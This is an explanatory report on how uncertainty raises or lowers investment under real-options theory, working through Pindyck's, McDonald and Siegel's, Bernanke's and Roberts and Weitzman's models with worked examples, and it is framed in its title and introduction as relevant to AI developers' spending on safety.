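# Investment under uncertainty: when uncertain returns raise or lower spending, and what this implies for spending on AI safety

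## What does it mean for uncertainty to raise or lower investment?

Investment under uncertainty is the study in economics of how firms decide whether, when and how much to spend on projects whose results they cannot predict. A firm building a factory does not know what its product will sell for in ten years, and a drug company does not know whether a compound will work in patients. Wong (2006) notes in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment Timing in a Real Options Model* that most of the literature expects uncertainty to discourage such spending, but argues that it sometimes encourages it. The usual argument for delay is that a firm that waits may learn something before it commits money it cannot get back. But with some projects, especially research, the firm learns nothing until it pays for them, and then uncertainty can lead it to spend sooner. AI developers face a similar problem when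 they decide how much to spend on safety without knowing how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be, or whether the research will work.

A good deal of the disagreement comes from the words. "Uncertainty" and "investment" each cover several things, so the vocabulary has to come first.

Spending is sunk, or irreversible, when the firm cannot recover it if the project turns out badly. Spending on an advertising campaign is one example. *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust* (Pindyck, 2005) gives a less obvious one, a steel mill. The owner can sell the mill only to another steel company, which will not pay much for it if the price of steel has fallen far enough for the owner to regret the purchase. Spending on airliners is easier to recover, because an airline can lease them or resell them in an active market.

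Net present value, or NPV, is the expected discounted payoff of a project minus its expected discounted cost, computed as if the firm fixed the whole plan today. At an interest rate of 5%, a machine that costs 100 now and brings in 110 one year from now has an NPV of 110/1.05 − 100, or about 4.8. The textbook rule is to invest when the NPV is positive. The rule's weakness is that it assumes a fixed plan, when firms can usually change their plans partway through.

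A real option is the right, without the obligation, to start, expand, pause or abandon a project later. For example, a company with a ten-year lease on an oil field may drill next year but does not have to. The word "real" distinguishes such rights from financial options on shares, though much the same mathematics is used to value both.

"More uncertainty" also needs a definition, because people often use the phrase to mean bad news. If a builder who quoted 3 now says "somewhere between 3 and 5", the average cost has risen, and a client who backs out may be reacting only to that. A mean-preserving spread makes outcomes more dispersed without changing their average. For example, a cost of exactly 3 becomes 2 or 4 with equal probability. In *Increasing Risk*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) proved that moving probability from the centre of a distribution to its tails, with the mean unchanged,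 is equivalent to adding noise that averages zero, and also to making the gamble worse for everyone who dislikes risk. A larger variance is not equivalent, because some risk-averse people may prefer the higher-variance gamble of two with the same mean. In the rest of this report, "more uncertainty" means a mean-preserving spread unless stated otherwise.

### Two small projects

*Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) describes two projects simple enough to work through by hand. In both, the interest rate is zero, the payoff is certain, and only the cost is uncertain.

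In the two-stage project, the firm pays 1 for an opening stage. Half the time this finishes the job; otherwise the job needs a second stage that costs 4. The finished job pays 2.8. The expected cost is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the NPV is 2.8 − 3 = −0.2, and by the textbook rule the firm should turn the project down.

But nothing obliges the firm to pay for the extra stage. Once it has spent 1 and discovered that it needs 4 more, it would be paying 4 to collect 2.8, so it stops. Half the time it collects 2.8 and half the time it walks away with nothing, having spent 1 in either case:

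−1 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 0.4

The firm should start. The right to stop is worth 0.6 here, because it spares the firm a loss of 1.2 half the time.

Now the moving-cost project. The firm can build today for 3, or wait one period, after which the cost will be either 2 or 4, with equal probability, and will stay there. The finished project pays 3.2. Building today yields 3.2 − 3 = 0.2, which is positive, so the textbook rule favours going ahead. A firm that waits will build only if the cost falls to 2:

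0.5 × (3.2 − 2) = 0.6

Waiting is better by 0.4, even though building today would make money. In the antitrust paper, Pindyck counts the lost option as part of the cost of investing. A firm that builds today spends 3 and gives up an option worth 0.6, so its full cost is 3.6, which is more than the payoff of 3.2. The argument depends on the spending being sunk. If the firm could build today and choose to get its 3 back next period, it would lose nothing by committing early.

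Uncertainty about cost makes the firm start the two-stage project, which it would otherwise have refused, and put off the moving-cost project, which it would otherwise have begun. The firm has a valuable option in both cases, but it learns nothing about the two-stage project by waiting, while news about the moving-cost project arrives whether or not the firm has spent anything.

Changing the source of the information confirms this. Suppose an outside engineer will announce next period, for free, whether the two-stage project needs its extra stage. The firm should now wait. Half the time it will learn that the whole job costs 1 and will gain 1.8, so waiting is worth 0.9, compared with 0.4 for starting without the information. Now suppose instead that the cost of the moving-cost project is already fixed at either 2 or 4, and that the firm can find out which only by spending the first 1. It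 then gains nothing by waiting and should build today for a gain of 0.2.

Crouzet and Eberly (2026), in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, make the same distinction. Greater uncertainty makes the right to abandon a project more valuable in both cases, but the cases differ in whether the firm must pay to generate the information. They call the pull towards waiting the delay effect and the pull towards spending the resolution effect. External uncertainty resolves with time, whether or not the firm invests, while technical uncertainty resolves only as the firm invests. Many projects involve both. Pindyck's example is a nuclear power plant, where nobody knows how hard construction will be until it is under way, and wages and safety regulations change whether or not anyone is building.

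### Four things that "investment" can mean

The claim that uncertainty raises investment may be about the value of the opportunity, meaning what somebody would pay for the right to undertake the project. It may also be about the investment threshold, which is the critical payoff or remaining cost at which the firm switches between investing and not investing, the date on which the firm starts, or the total amount it can expect to spend. Pindyck's two projects show that uncertainty can affect these quantities differently. Each entry below gives the result when the cost is certain to be 3, then when it is uncertain.

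| | Two-stage project (payoff 2.8) | Moving-cost project (payoff 3.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the opportunity | 0, then 0.4 | 0.2, then 0.6 |
| Lowest payoff that justifies starting today | 3, then 2 | 3, then 4 |
| Date of starting | never, then today | today, then next period or never |
| Expected total outlay | 0, then 1 | 3, then 1 |

Only the value moves the same way in both columns. This is because a firm that can refuse a bad deal collects V − K when the cost K is below the payoff V, and zero otherwise. If the possible costs spread out, the good outcomes get better while the bad ones never fall below zero. The function max(0, V − K) is convex in K, and by a theorem of Rothschild and Stiglitz, a mean-preserving spread never lowers the average of a convex function, but it can leave it unchanged. If the cost of the moving-cost project could only change to 2.9 or 3.1, the firm would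 build in either case, and the right to refuse would be worth nothing.

The value of the opportunity is a poor guide to what the firm will do next. For any payoff V between 2 and 4, the two-stage project is worth −1 + V/2, and the moving-cost project is worth the same amount, (V − 2)/2, if the firm waits. Two firms could therefore hold opportunities with equal values and equal payoffs, and one would spend today while the other waited.

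The two-stage project is worth starting when −1 + V/2 is at least zero, that is, when V is at least 2. For the moving-cost project, building today yields V − 3 and waiting yields V/2 − 1, so building today is at least as good as waiting only when V is at least 4. If costs were certain, the threshold would be 3 for both projects.

Pindyck's full model, in which the expected cost changes continuously as time passes and as work proceeds, gives the same pattern with less convenient numbers. A project there pays 10, the firm can spend at most 2 a year, and interest is 5%. With no uncertainty, the firm invests as long as the remaining cost is below 8.93. Technical uncertainty large enough to make the standard deviation of the total cost equal to its average lifts that limit to 13.77. External fluctuations of 20% a year cut it to 4.95. Yet for a project with an expected cost of 8.92, right at the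 margin, both changes make the opportunity more valuable, from zero to 1.60 and to 2.16 respectively. (The threshold here is a cost, so a higher one means a readier firm. When the threshold is a payoff, a higher one means a more reluctant firm. The literature uses both.)

### Thresholds, dates and totals

Uncertainty can raise the payoff a firm requires before it invests today and still make the firm more likely to invest eventually. If the payoff of the moving-cost project is lowered to 2.8, a firm facing a certain cost of 3 never builds. If the cost is instead about to change to either 2 or 4, each equally likely, the firm waits and builds if the cost falls to 2. The uncertainty raises the payoff needed to build today from 3 to 4, but it also raises the probability that the firm will ever build from zero to one half.

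Sarkar (2000), in *On the investment–uncertainty relationship in a real options model*, found that in a standard model, too, more uncertainty raises the probability of investing in certain situations. Sarkar measured this as the probability that the project's value reaches the threshold within a set period. Uncertainty can raise that probability because a value that swings widely might reach a distant threshold that a nearly constant value would not reach in time. Lund (2005), in *How to analyze the investment–uncertainty relationship in real option models?*, agrees that the total effect can be positive or negative, but objects that a probability is not the best measure of investment.

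Wong measures the expected date instead. Write V₀ for what the project is worth today, V* for the threshold, α for the average growth rate of the project's value and σ for its volatility. The expected time until the firm invests is

ln(V*/V₀) / (α − σ²/2)

Volatility appears in the denominator, so it changes the expected investment date even when the threshold stays the same. Suppose the project's value grows by 5% a year on average and has to double before the firm will invest. The expected wait is about 15 years if volatility is 10% a year, and about 23 years if it is 20%. Higher volatility lengthens the wait because equal percentage falls and rises do not cancel. A fall of 20% followed by a rise of 20% leaves the project at 96% of its starting value.

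In Wong's model, the threshold for investing first falls and then rises as volatility increases. The expected investment date also gets earlier and then later, but it turns at a lower level of volatility. Between the two turning points, more volatility delays investment on average even though it lowers the threshold.

The initial fall in the threshold depends on the project's value moving with the stock market. Investors then demand a higher return when volatility rises, which makes waiting less attractive, so the discount rate changes along with the spread of outcomes. Lund denies that one can generally assume market-related risk grows with volatility. When the project's value is uncorrelated with the market, both the threshold and the expected wait in Wong's own equations rise with uncertainty throughout. The distinction between a threshold and a date does not depend on the initial fall.

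Expected total outlay has the least regular response to uncertainty, which is a problem because spending is what appears in company accounts. Suppose the extra stage of the two-stage project costs either 2 − s or 2 + s, with equal probability, and the payoff is still 2.8. The expected total cost is 3 for every value of s, so raising s is a pure mean-preserving spread. Pindyck's version has s = 2. While s is below 1.2, the right to stop is not valuable enough to make the project worth starting, and the firm spends nothing. At s = 1.2 the project just breaks even. A firm that starts pays 1, then half the time pays 0.8 more to finish, so its expected outlay jumps from zero to 1.4. As s rises from 1.2 to 2, the lower of the two possible costs falls to zero, and expected outlay falls to 1.

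Over that last stretch, the opportunity's value rises from zero to 0.4, and the lowest payoff that justifies starting falls from 2.8 to 2. By both measures uncertainty encourages investment, but the firm's expected spending on the project falls.

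## Why can uncertainty make a firm wait?

In the moving-cost project, the firm was waiting for one piece of news that would arrive on a known date. Usually there is no such date, and prices and demand keep changing. A firm that always waited for more news would never build anything, so it needs a rule for when to stop waiting. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) derives the rule that much of the later work starts from.

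In their basic model, a firm can at any time pay a fixed sunk cost I for a project worth V, the present value of the cash the project would bring in if the firm built it today. The firm knows today's V but not next year's. V follows geometric Brownian motion, so it changes continually by random percentages, and past changes don't help predict the next one. An average growth rate and a volatility σ describe the whole process. For example, a value of 100 with no average growth and a volatility of 0.2 a year has about a two-thirds chance of being between 80 and 120 a year later. Raising σ while leaving average growth alone spreads out the project's possible future values without changing their mean, which is called a mean-preserving spread.

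A firm that waits gives up the cash the finished project would have paid. Write δ for that cash per year as a share of V (the payout rate) and r for the interest rate. If investors are indifferent to risk, V grows at r − δ a year on average. The firm should invest as soon as V/I reaches b/(b − 1), where

b = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}

To see where this comes from, suppose the firm picks some trigger C above today's value and plans to invest when V first reaches it. It will then gain C − I, but at an unknown date, and perhaps never. The present value of 1 paid at that moment is (V/C)^b, so the plan is worth

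(C − I) × (V/C)^b

A higher trigger means a larger gain and a longer wait. The best trigger is I × b/(b − 1), whatever V is today.

If a project costs 100 and is now worth 100, with r and δ both at 4% and volatility at 0.2, then b is exactly 2. Investing today would gain the firm nothing. A plan to invest when V reaches 150 is worth 50 × (100/150)², or about 22. Waiting for 200 is worth 25, and waiting for 300 is worth about 22. Even if V were already 150, the firm should turn down a certain gain of 50, because waiting for 200 would be worth 100 × (150/200)², or about 56.

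With r and δ still at 4%, the required ratio of V to I is about 1.4 at a volatility of 0.1, 2 at 0.2, and 3.7 at 0.4. McDonald and Siegel give 0.2 as the volatility of the stock market as a whole, so that value is not extreme. The published version, McDonald and Siegel (1986), reports that for reasonable parameter values a firm should wait until a project is worth twice what it costs.

Wong, like many later authors, gets the same threshold from two conditions on the option's value. Value matching requires the option to be worth V − I at the threshold, which is what the firm receives by using it. This holds for any trigger the firm might choose, so it can't identify the best one. Smooth pasting requires the option's value to also be rising one for one with V at that point.

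Suppose the firm in the example chose 150 as its trigger. Just below 150, the option's value would change by only 0.67 for each change of 1 in V, while above 150 the payoff from building rises by 1. Small rises and falls in V are about equally likely, so 150 is too early: a firm that waited briefly at 150 would gain 1 if V rose by 1 and lose only 0.67 if V fell by 1. If the firm chose 300, the option would be worth about 187 when V was 290, but building then would yield 190, so 300 is too late. Only with a trigger of 200 does the option's value just below the trigger change by exactly 1 for each change of 1 in V, matching the payoff from building.

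Some of this waiting is due to expected growth in V rather than uncertainty. If V were certain to grow by 2% a year and interest were 4%, the firm should still wait until V was twice I. Each year of delay saves 4% of the cost and loses 2% of the value, and these amounts are equal when V is 2I. Adding volatility of 0.2 raises the required ratio from 2 to about 3.4. Uncertainty can also justify waiting when the project is expected to shrink. McDonald and Siegel calculate that with interest at 2% and volatility of about 0.32, a firm should require a margin of 20% over cost even if it expects the project to lose a quarter of its value over the next year.

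### The bad news principle

McDonald and Siegel explain the higher threshold by the large favourable swings that volatility makes more likely, which suggests that the firm waits in the hope of something better. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives a different explanation, in which only the possible bad outcomes matter.

Suppose a factory costs 100 to build this year or next, and interest is zero. If the firm builds now, the factory earns 10 this year. Next year the firm will learn whether the factory is worth 150 or 60 from then on, each equally likely. Building now yields 10 + 105 − 100 = 15 on average. A firm that waits will build only after good news, so waiting yields 0.5 × (150 − 100) = 25 on average, and the firm should wait.

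If the good outcome rises from 150 to 1,000, building now yields 440 and waiting yields 450. The project is far better than before, but the firm should still wait, and the margin is still 10. The size of the good outcome doesn't affect the comparison because the firm would collect it under either plan. Waiting means missing 10, but it also avoids a loss of 40 half the time, which is worth 20 on average.

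If the bad outcome is 85 instead of 60, the expected loss is only 7.5. This is less than the 10 in earnings the firm would miss by waiting, so it should build immediately. This is true even if the good outcome is only 110, so the firm should go ahead with a project whose NPV is 7.5 but postpone one whose NPV is 440.

Bernanke's general rule is that a firm should invest only if the cost of delay exceeds the average size of a mistake multiplied by the probability that the next news will show the investment to be one. A wider spread of bad outcomes makes waiting more attractive, even if the good outcomes improve by more. Bernanke notes that the rule applies even to investors who enjoy gambling, so it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

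Bernanke applied the rule to an economy that imports energy and whose suppliers have just formed a cartel. Investors can build energy-using machines, which do best if the cartel collapses, or energy-saving machines, which do better if it lasts. The investors may stop investing entirely for a while, even though both kinds of machine always earn something, uninvested money earns nothing, and they are indifferent to risk. They wait until the cartel either collapses or lasts long enough to convince them that it is permanent, then spend everything they have saved at once.

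Higher returns don't necessarily end the pause. Suppose the return on energy-using machines rose a thousandfold without the cartel and tenfold with it, and the return on energy-saving machines rose a hundredfold. Bernanke expects investment would probably fall to zero, because choosing the wrong machine would cost much more.

Bernanke introduced the name "bad news principle" in the version of the paper he published in 1983. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, extends the principle to a project whose profits go up and down indefinitely. The firm should invest once the project would be worth its cost even if profits could never rise above today's level. In McDonald and Siegel's model, capping profits at today's level would reduce the project's value from V to V × (b − 1)/b, so Maoz's rule gives the same threshold as theirs. When b is 2, half of the project's value comes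 from the prospect of profits higher than today's, and the firm should ignore that half when deciding whether to invest now. Maoz points out that a regulation lowering only profits above the threshold makes the project less valuable without changing when the firm invests.

### What the delay effect needs

The cost has to be sunk. If the firm could resell the factory for 85 after bad news, the mistake would cost it 15 instead of 40, and it should build now. Bernanke doubts that second-hand markets make much difference in practice, because bad news lowers resale prices too, as with Pindyck's steel mill. (Money is not the only thing a decision can use up for good. McDonald and Siegel open with a canal through the Everglades, which would do permanent ecological damage.)

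The firm must also be able to postpone the investment. If this is its last chance to build, the ordinary NPV rule is correct, because the alternative is to get nothing. If the chance expires some years from now, the threshold lies between the project's cost and the threshold for an opportunity that never expires (Cappuccio and Moretto, 2001, *Comments on the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship in a Real Option Model*).

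Waiting makes sense only if news will arrive from outside, and soon enough to justify the delay. If the firm will learn nothing about the factory next year, it loses 10 by waiting and gains nothing. Bernanke therefore argues that uncertainty has no effect on the decision if nobody expects it to shrink soon. He pictures an investor's beliefs as an urn of white and black marbles, to which each new observation adds one marble. If the urn contains one marble of each colour, the next observation changes the estimated chance of success from 1/2 to 1/3 or 2/3, but if it contains fifty of each, the estimate barely changes. In his model, investors with fewer marbles invest less, because they have more to learn by waiting.

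Finally, the model assumes that no rival can take the project while the firm waits. McDonald and Siegel find that if a competitor's invention could suddenly make the project worthless, a greater chance of this has the same effect as a higher interest rate. In the example with volatility of 0.2, a 10% chance each year lowers the required ratio from 2 to about 1.5.

### Why a higher threshold can still mean more investment

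When all of these conditions hold, more volatility raises the threshold, but it can also raise Sarkar's measure of investment, the probability of reaching the threshold within a set period. With V* for the threshold and α for average growth, as before, T for the length of the period and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, that probability is

Φ(s₁) + (V*/V)^(2α/σ² − 1) × Φ(s₂)

where s₁ = [ln(V/V*) + (α − σ²/2)T]/(σ√T), and s₂ is the same except that the term with T in the numerator has a minus sign in front of it.

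The table applies this to a project that costs 100. Interest and payout are both 4%, as before, so α is zero. One firm's project is initially worth 80 and the other's is worth 130.

| Volatility | Threshold | Chance of investing within 10 years, starting at 80 | Starting at 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 142 | 5% | 74% |
| 0.2 | 200 | 9% | 39% |
| 0.4 | 373 | 9% | 22% |

The project worth 130 starts close to the lowest threshold, so higher volatility mainly makes investment less likely by raising the threshold. The project worth 80 starts far below the threshold and needs large swings in value to reach it. Doubling volatility from 0.1 to 0.2 raises its threshold by 40% but makes investment within ten years nearly twice as likely. The chance eventually falls again as volatility rises, and is about 8% at a volatility of 0.6.

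More volatility can also make a firm more likely to invest within a decade but less likely to ever invest. The probability that the project worth 80 ever reaches its threshold, V*, is 80/V*, which is 56% at a volatility of 0.1, 40% at 0.2 and 21% at 0.4.

Sarkar and Wong both let the discount rate rise with volatility in their calculations. Cappuccio and Moretto find that higher volatility can make investment more likely even without this. They kept the payout rate fixed, started with a project worth exactly its cost, and calculated the probability of investing within five years. Moderate increases in volatility raised that probability when the interest rate was higher than the payout rate and lowered it otherwise.

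The distance to the threshold also explains this. If the payout rate is at least as high as the interest rate, a project with little volatility has a threshold barely above its cost. A project worth its cost is then already close to the threshold, and more volatility only raises the threshold. If the interest rate is higher, the firm has a reason to wait even without volatility, as it did when V was certain to grow. The project then starts well below its threshold, and volatility can make it more likely to reach it.

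### Uncertainty about the present

So far the firm has known what its project is worth today and been unsure only about the future. But firms are often unsure about the present too, and this can have the opposite effect on investment. *Incomplete Information and Irreversible Investment* (Adams, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, models a firm that can buy capital but never sell it. The firm buys more when its capital is low enough relative to its productivity, and otherwise lets its capital wear out. It gets only a noisy signal of its current productivity and learns the true figure after a delay, for example when it closes its accounts.

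The range in which the firm does nothing widens when productivity becomes more volatile, as in McDonald and Siegel's model, and narrows when the signal becomes noisier.

The reason is that the firm can't escape the noise by waiting. In three months it may know what its productivity is today, but productivity will have changed by then, and the firm will be just as unsure of the new figure. If τ is the delay, σₐ the volatility of productivity and σₙ the volatility of the noise, the variance of the firm's error is always

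τσₐ²σₙ²/(σₐ² + σₙ²)

Noise doesn't make the firm's estimate of its productivity more volatile either. The estimate's volatility is σₐ however noisy the signal is. So noise doesn't raise the value of waiting, whereas a rise in σₐ does, because the firm can then expect larger changes in its estimate.

Noise does give the firm a reason to buy, because in the model the firm gains more from capital if its productivity turns out to be double the estimate than it loses if it turns out to be half. But this reason depends on Adams and colleagues' choice to keep the average logarithm of productivity fixed. The average of 2 and 1/2 is 1.25, so in their model a noisier signal comes with higher average productivity. If average productivity stayed the same, noise would lower the expected immediate return on capital, because in their production function that return rises less than in proportion to productivity.

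Higher volatility also makes the firm's errors larger, which partly offsets the delay effect, so volatility discourages investment less when the firm's signals are noisy.

Adams and colleagues tested the model on Japanese government surveys from 2004 to 2018, which record firms' sales forecasts along with their investment. They measured noise by checking whether a recent change in a firm's productivity predicted the error in its next sales forecast. A firm that fully understood the change would already have included it in the forecast. In most of the 30 industries, firms underreacted. Adams and colleagues counted a firm as inactive if it invested 1% or less of its fixed capital in half a year, as in 36.6% of observations. In industries where underreaction was one standard deviation higher, firms were about 5 percentage points less likely to be inactive, after controlling for the firm's size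 and productivity and the industry's capital intensity and sales volatility.

The model predicts this direction, but the evidence is fairly weak. Underreaction varies only between industries, so the test in effect compares 30 industries, and some other difference between them could explain the result. The effect is also suspiciously large. When Adams and colleagues ran similar regressions on data simulated from their own model, the effect was only about 1 percentage point.

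A second test, which compares each firm with itself over time, comes closer to the simulated result. After a rise in productivity, firms in industries with more underreaction were more likely than other firms to remain inactive. But that result supports a different prediction of the model, that firms with noisy information respond slowly to changes. It doesn't test whether noise narrows the range in which firms do nothing. In the first set of regressions, firms in industries with more volatile sales growth were inactive more often, as the delay effect predicts.

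## Why can uncertainty make a firm spend sooner?

In the two-stage project, the firm got all its news at once, but most research produces news a little at a time. In Crouzet and Eberly's example of the resolution effect, a drug company runs trials, drops the drug if they fail and keeps investing if they succeed. After each trial, it has to decide whether the next one is worth paying for. Roberts and Weitzman (1981) derive a rule for that decision in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*.

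Their project passes through a fixed series of stages and pays nothing until the firm has completed all of them. The firm pays for each stage as it goes and can stop at any point, but it can't get its money back. Write B for the benefit the firm currently expects from the finished project, before subtracting any development costs, and C for the expected cost of the stages still to come. The true benefit is normally distributed around B with standard deviation s. Each stage reveals part of it, so B moves up or down and s shrinks. Roberts and Weitzman assume that s shrinks in proportion to C, so that when half of the expected cost remains, half of s remains too. The firm should continue as long as

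C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ B]

where Y is a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation s. The right-hand side is the average of all the values of Y that are at least B. It equals s × φ(B/s) / [1 − Φ(B/s)], where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative distribution, as before.

When s is zero, this is the textbook rule that B must be at least C. A larger s lowers the B required. The table shows how low B can be when the remaining stages have an expected cost of 100.

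| Standard deviation of the benefit | Lowest expected benefit that justifies continuing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 79 |
| 100 | 30 |
| 125 | 0 |
| 200 | −104 |

In the last row, the firm should go ahead even though it expects the finished project to lose 104 and expects to pay another 100 to finish it. It is paying for the chance that early results will raise B. If they don't, it will stop long before it has spent 100.

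Roberts and Weitzman also work out what the project is worth. If B* is the lowest acceptable B, a project that the firm should continue is worth

(B − C) + E[max(Y − B, 0)] / Pr(Y ≥ B*)

B − C is the ordinary NPV, and the rest is the value of the information. When B, C and s are all 100, the NPV is zero but the project is worth about 22. About 8 of this, the numerator, comes from the right to discard a bad result at the end, after paying for every stage. Dividing by the probability, 0.38 here, adds the other 14, which comes from being able to stop earlier and save the remaining costs.

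Some tests are optional. For example, an oil company can build a rig without first doing a seismic survey, and the survey doesn't change how much oil is there. Roberts and Weitzman find that the company should keep testing while its estimate of the net benefit is close to zero. It should build only once the estimate is far enough above zero, and give up only once it is far enough below. More uncertainty widens the range of estimates in which the company should keep testing, so it can make the company spend on surveys sooner and build the rig later. The resolution effect applies to the spending that produces the information. If that spending is separate from the main investment, the main investment may have to wait.

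### Synthetic fuel from coal

Weitzman, Newey and Rabin (1981), in *Sequential R&D Strategy for Synfuels*, applied the rule to the United States government's decision in 1980 about whether to subsidise the production of liquid fuel from coal. They thought the government only had to decide whether coal fuel looked good enough to justify investigating it further. The public debate was about whether to launch a crash programme to build an industry producing one or two million barrels a day by 1990, which Weitzman and colleagues thought was the wrong question.

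Their main case is a programme of $10 billion in subsidies, enough to build and run three to five full-sized plants, each using a different process. They estimated that the programme would remove uncertainty about the cost per barrel, which had a standard deviation of $10. If the results were good, an industry producing a million barrels a day could start up ten years later. At an interest rate of 5%, the subsidies come to about $2.50 for each barrel the industry would ever produce, with later barrels discounted to their present value.

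A government that had to decide everything at once should therefore approve the programme only if it expected coal fuel to be at least $2.50 a barrel cheaper than oil, but one that could stop along the way should approve it even if it expected coal fuel to cost up to $11 a barrel more.

At the time, Weitzman and colleagues put the cost of coal fuel at $44 a barrel, including a $10 allowance for overruns, and the price of oil at $30. A $14 gap was too large to justify starting, but the decision depended on the gap in 1990. Coal and other raw materials made up about $12 of the $44. If only that part rose with the price of oil, oil would have to rise by 1.5% a year more than inflation to narrow the gap to $11. If half of the cost rose with oil, the required rise was 3.2%. Weitzman and colleagues concluded that starting was justified under a plausible range of conditions, though not if the real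 price of oil stayed flat.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a higher oil price would make synthetic fuel competitive. This is partly because, as the paper itself points out, estimates of the cost of synthetic fuel had stayed just above the price of oil for more than 25 years, and had even jumped when oil did. If that continued, a higher oil price wouldn't close the gap.

The $11 limit applies only at the start. In the model, it falls in proportion to the subsidies still to be paid, so it is $5.50 after $5 billion has been paid. A programme that begins with an expected gap of $11 and gets no encouraging results should therefore end quickly. Weitzman and colleagues advised the government to drop coal fuel after a disaster, or even if its expectations stayed the same for some time.

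The limit also depends on how often the government can stop. If its only chance to stop came after it had spent the whole $10 billion, the limit in the main case would be about $3.35 instead of $11. Weitzman and colleagues tried nine combinations of subsidy and uncertainty, and in each one, allowing only one review cut the limit by more than half.

### When the cost is what the firm learns about

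In Roberts and Weitzman's model, uncertainty about the cost of each stage doesn't affect the decision, because the firm can't use what it paid for one stage to predict what it will pay for the next. In Pindyck's model, the payoff V is certain, but uncertainty about cost matters because the firm learns how much work remains as it proceeds.

Let C again be the expected remaining cost. If the firm spends a small amount h, C falls by h on average, but the work may go better or worse than planned, and the change in C has a variance of σ²Ch. C doesn't change if the firm spends nothing, so all of the uncertainty is technical, and σ measures how much there is.

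Suppose there is no discounting, and write F(C) for the value of the project. If the firm is right to spend h, then

F(C) = −h + F(C) − h × F′(C) + ½σ²Ch × F″(C)

The first term on the right is the money spent. The term with F′, the slope of F, is the value of the expected progress. (F′ is negative because a project with more work left is worth less.) The last term is the value of the surprise. F is convex, because the firm can abandon the project, so a pleasant surprise raises F by more than an equally large unpleasant one lowers it. Cancelling F(C) and dividing by h gives

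½σ²C × F″(C) = 1 + F′(C)

When no work remains, the project is worth V, so F(0) = V. The solutions that satisfy this have the form

F(C) = V − C + a × C^(1 + 2/σ²)

where a is a constant. V − C is what the project would be worth if the firm had to finish it, and the last term is the value of the right to abandon it.

Value matching and smooth pasting at the threshold C* determine both a and C*. A firm that stops gets nothing, whatever C is, so F and its slope must both be zero there. Setting the slope to zero gives

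a × C*^(2/σ²) = σ²/(2 + σ²)

Putting this into F(C*) = 0 gives V − C* + C* × σ²/(2 + σ²) = 0, and therefore

C* = (1 + σ²/2)V

With no uncertainty, the firm should start if it expects the project to cost less than its payoff, V. The limit rises to 1.125V when σ is 0.5 and to 1.5V when σ is 1. So when σ is 1, the firm should start a project that pays 10 even if it expects the total cost to be 14, because the limit is 15.

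Pindyck shows that the standard deviation of a project's total cost is σ/√(2 − σ²) times its expected value, or 38% of it when σ is 0.5 and 100% when σ is 1. He considers 25% to 50% ordinary for real projects, which gives limits of only about 1.06V to 1.2V, so the effect is moderate for most building projects. He expects much larger values of σ in research and development.

The extra term, σ²V/2, is the value at the threshold of being able to abandon the project. This option is valuable because the firm learns by spending when to use it. Each additional dollar buys some progress and some information. The information is worth ½σ²C × F″(C), which equals (C/C*)^(2/σ²). At the threshold this is exactly one dollar. F′ is zero there, so a little progress is worth nothing, and the firm spends only to find out whether the project will be cheaper to finish than expected. If σ is 1 and the remaining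 cost has fallen to two thirds of C*, the information is worth 44 cents per dollar spent and the progress 56 cents. Close to completion, almost all of the return comes from progress.

A firm facing a remaining cost above C* should give up for good rather than wait, because nothing will change unless it spends.

### Nuclear power plants in 1982

Pindyck added discounting and external uncertainty to the model and applied it to American utilities at the end of 1982. Construction costs had been rising sharply, and the accident at Three Mile Island had happened about three years earlier. Some utilities had cancelled plants they had already started. Marble Hill in Indiana was 35% complete, and Zimmer was more than 90% complete.

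A kilowatt of nuclear capacity was worth about $2,000 (in 1985 dollars) and had an average expected cost of $1,435. A utility could spend about a tenth of that cost each year. Pindyck estimated technical uncertainty from how much expected costs varied across the 50 to 60 plants in a Tennessee Valley Authority survey. The standard deviation was 46% of the average cost, or 17% after adjusting for factors such as location and the builder's experience. The corresponding values of σ, the measure of technical uncertainty, are 0.59 and 0.24. Pindyck used year-to-year changes in the average cost to estimate external uncertainty, and found a volatility of 7% to 20% a year. Most of this came from regulators repeatedly changing the rules.

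The table gives the highest expected cost per kilowatt at which a utility should build.

| Technical uncertainty (σ) | No external uncertainty | 7% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,550 | $1,251 | $867 |
| 0.24 | $1,609 | $1,260 | $871 |
| 0.59 | $1,881 | $1,293 | $887 |

Even without uncertainty, the limit is well below $2,000, because a utility pays for years before it has a working plant. In the first column, technical uncertainty raises the limit by 4% to 21%, and the average plant is worth building in every row. But with either level of external uncertainty, the utility should wait to see what regulators do. At 20% external uncertainty, it should suspend even a plant that is nearly 40% complete, assuming that it can stop for free and restart later.

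Pindyck takes this as support for some of the cancellations, but it doesn't explain the one at Zimmer unless finishing the last tenth of that plant would have cost several times the average.

The estimates are rough. The utilities may have understood differences between their plants that the regression couldn't explain, in which case technical uncertainty was smaller than Pindyck assumed. The 20% figure for external uncertainty assumes that utilities expected costs to rise by 5% a year, but the model includes no such trend. If utilities did expect rising costs, they had a reason to build sooner, and the limits in the last column are too low.

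### How fast to spend

In Pindyck's main model, the firm spends either as fast as it can or not at all, because a dollar buys the same expected progress at any speed. Grossman and Shapiro's *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs* (1985; journal version 1986) instead assumes that doubling a research budget less than doubles the rate of progress. The firm in this model is working towards a prize W and doesn't know how much progress it will take to reach it, so it has to choose a pace and may want to change it later.

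If spending c a year produces progress of f(c), the best rate of spending satisfies

f(c)/f′(c) − c = rV

where r is the interest rate and V is now the current value of the research programme. The more valuable the programme is, the faster the firm should spend. If progress is proportional to the square root of spending, the formula reduces to c = rV, so at an interest rate of 4%, a programme worth 50 should get 2 a year.

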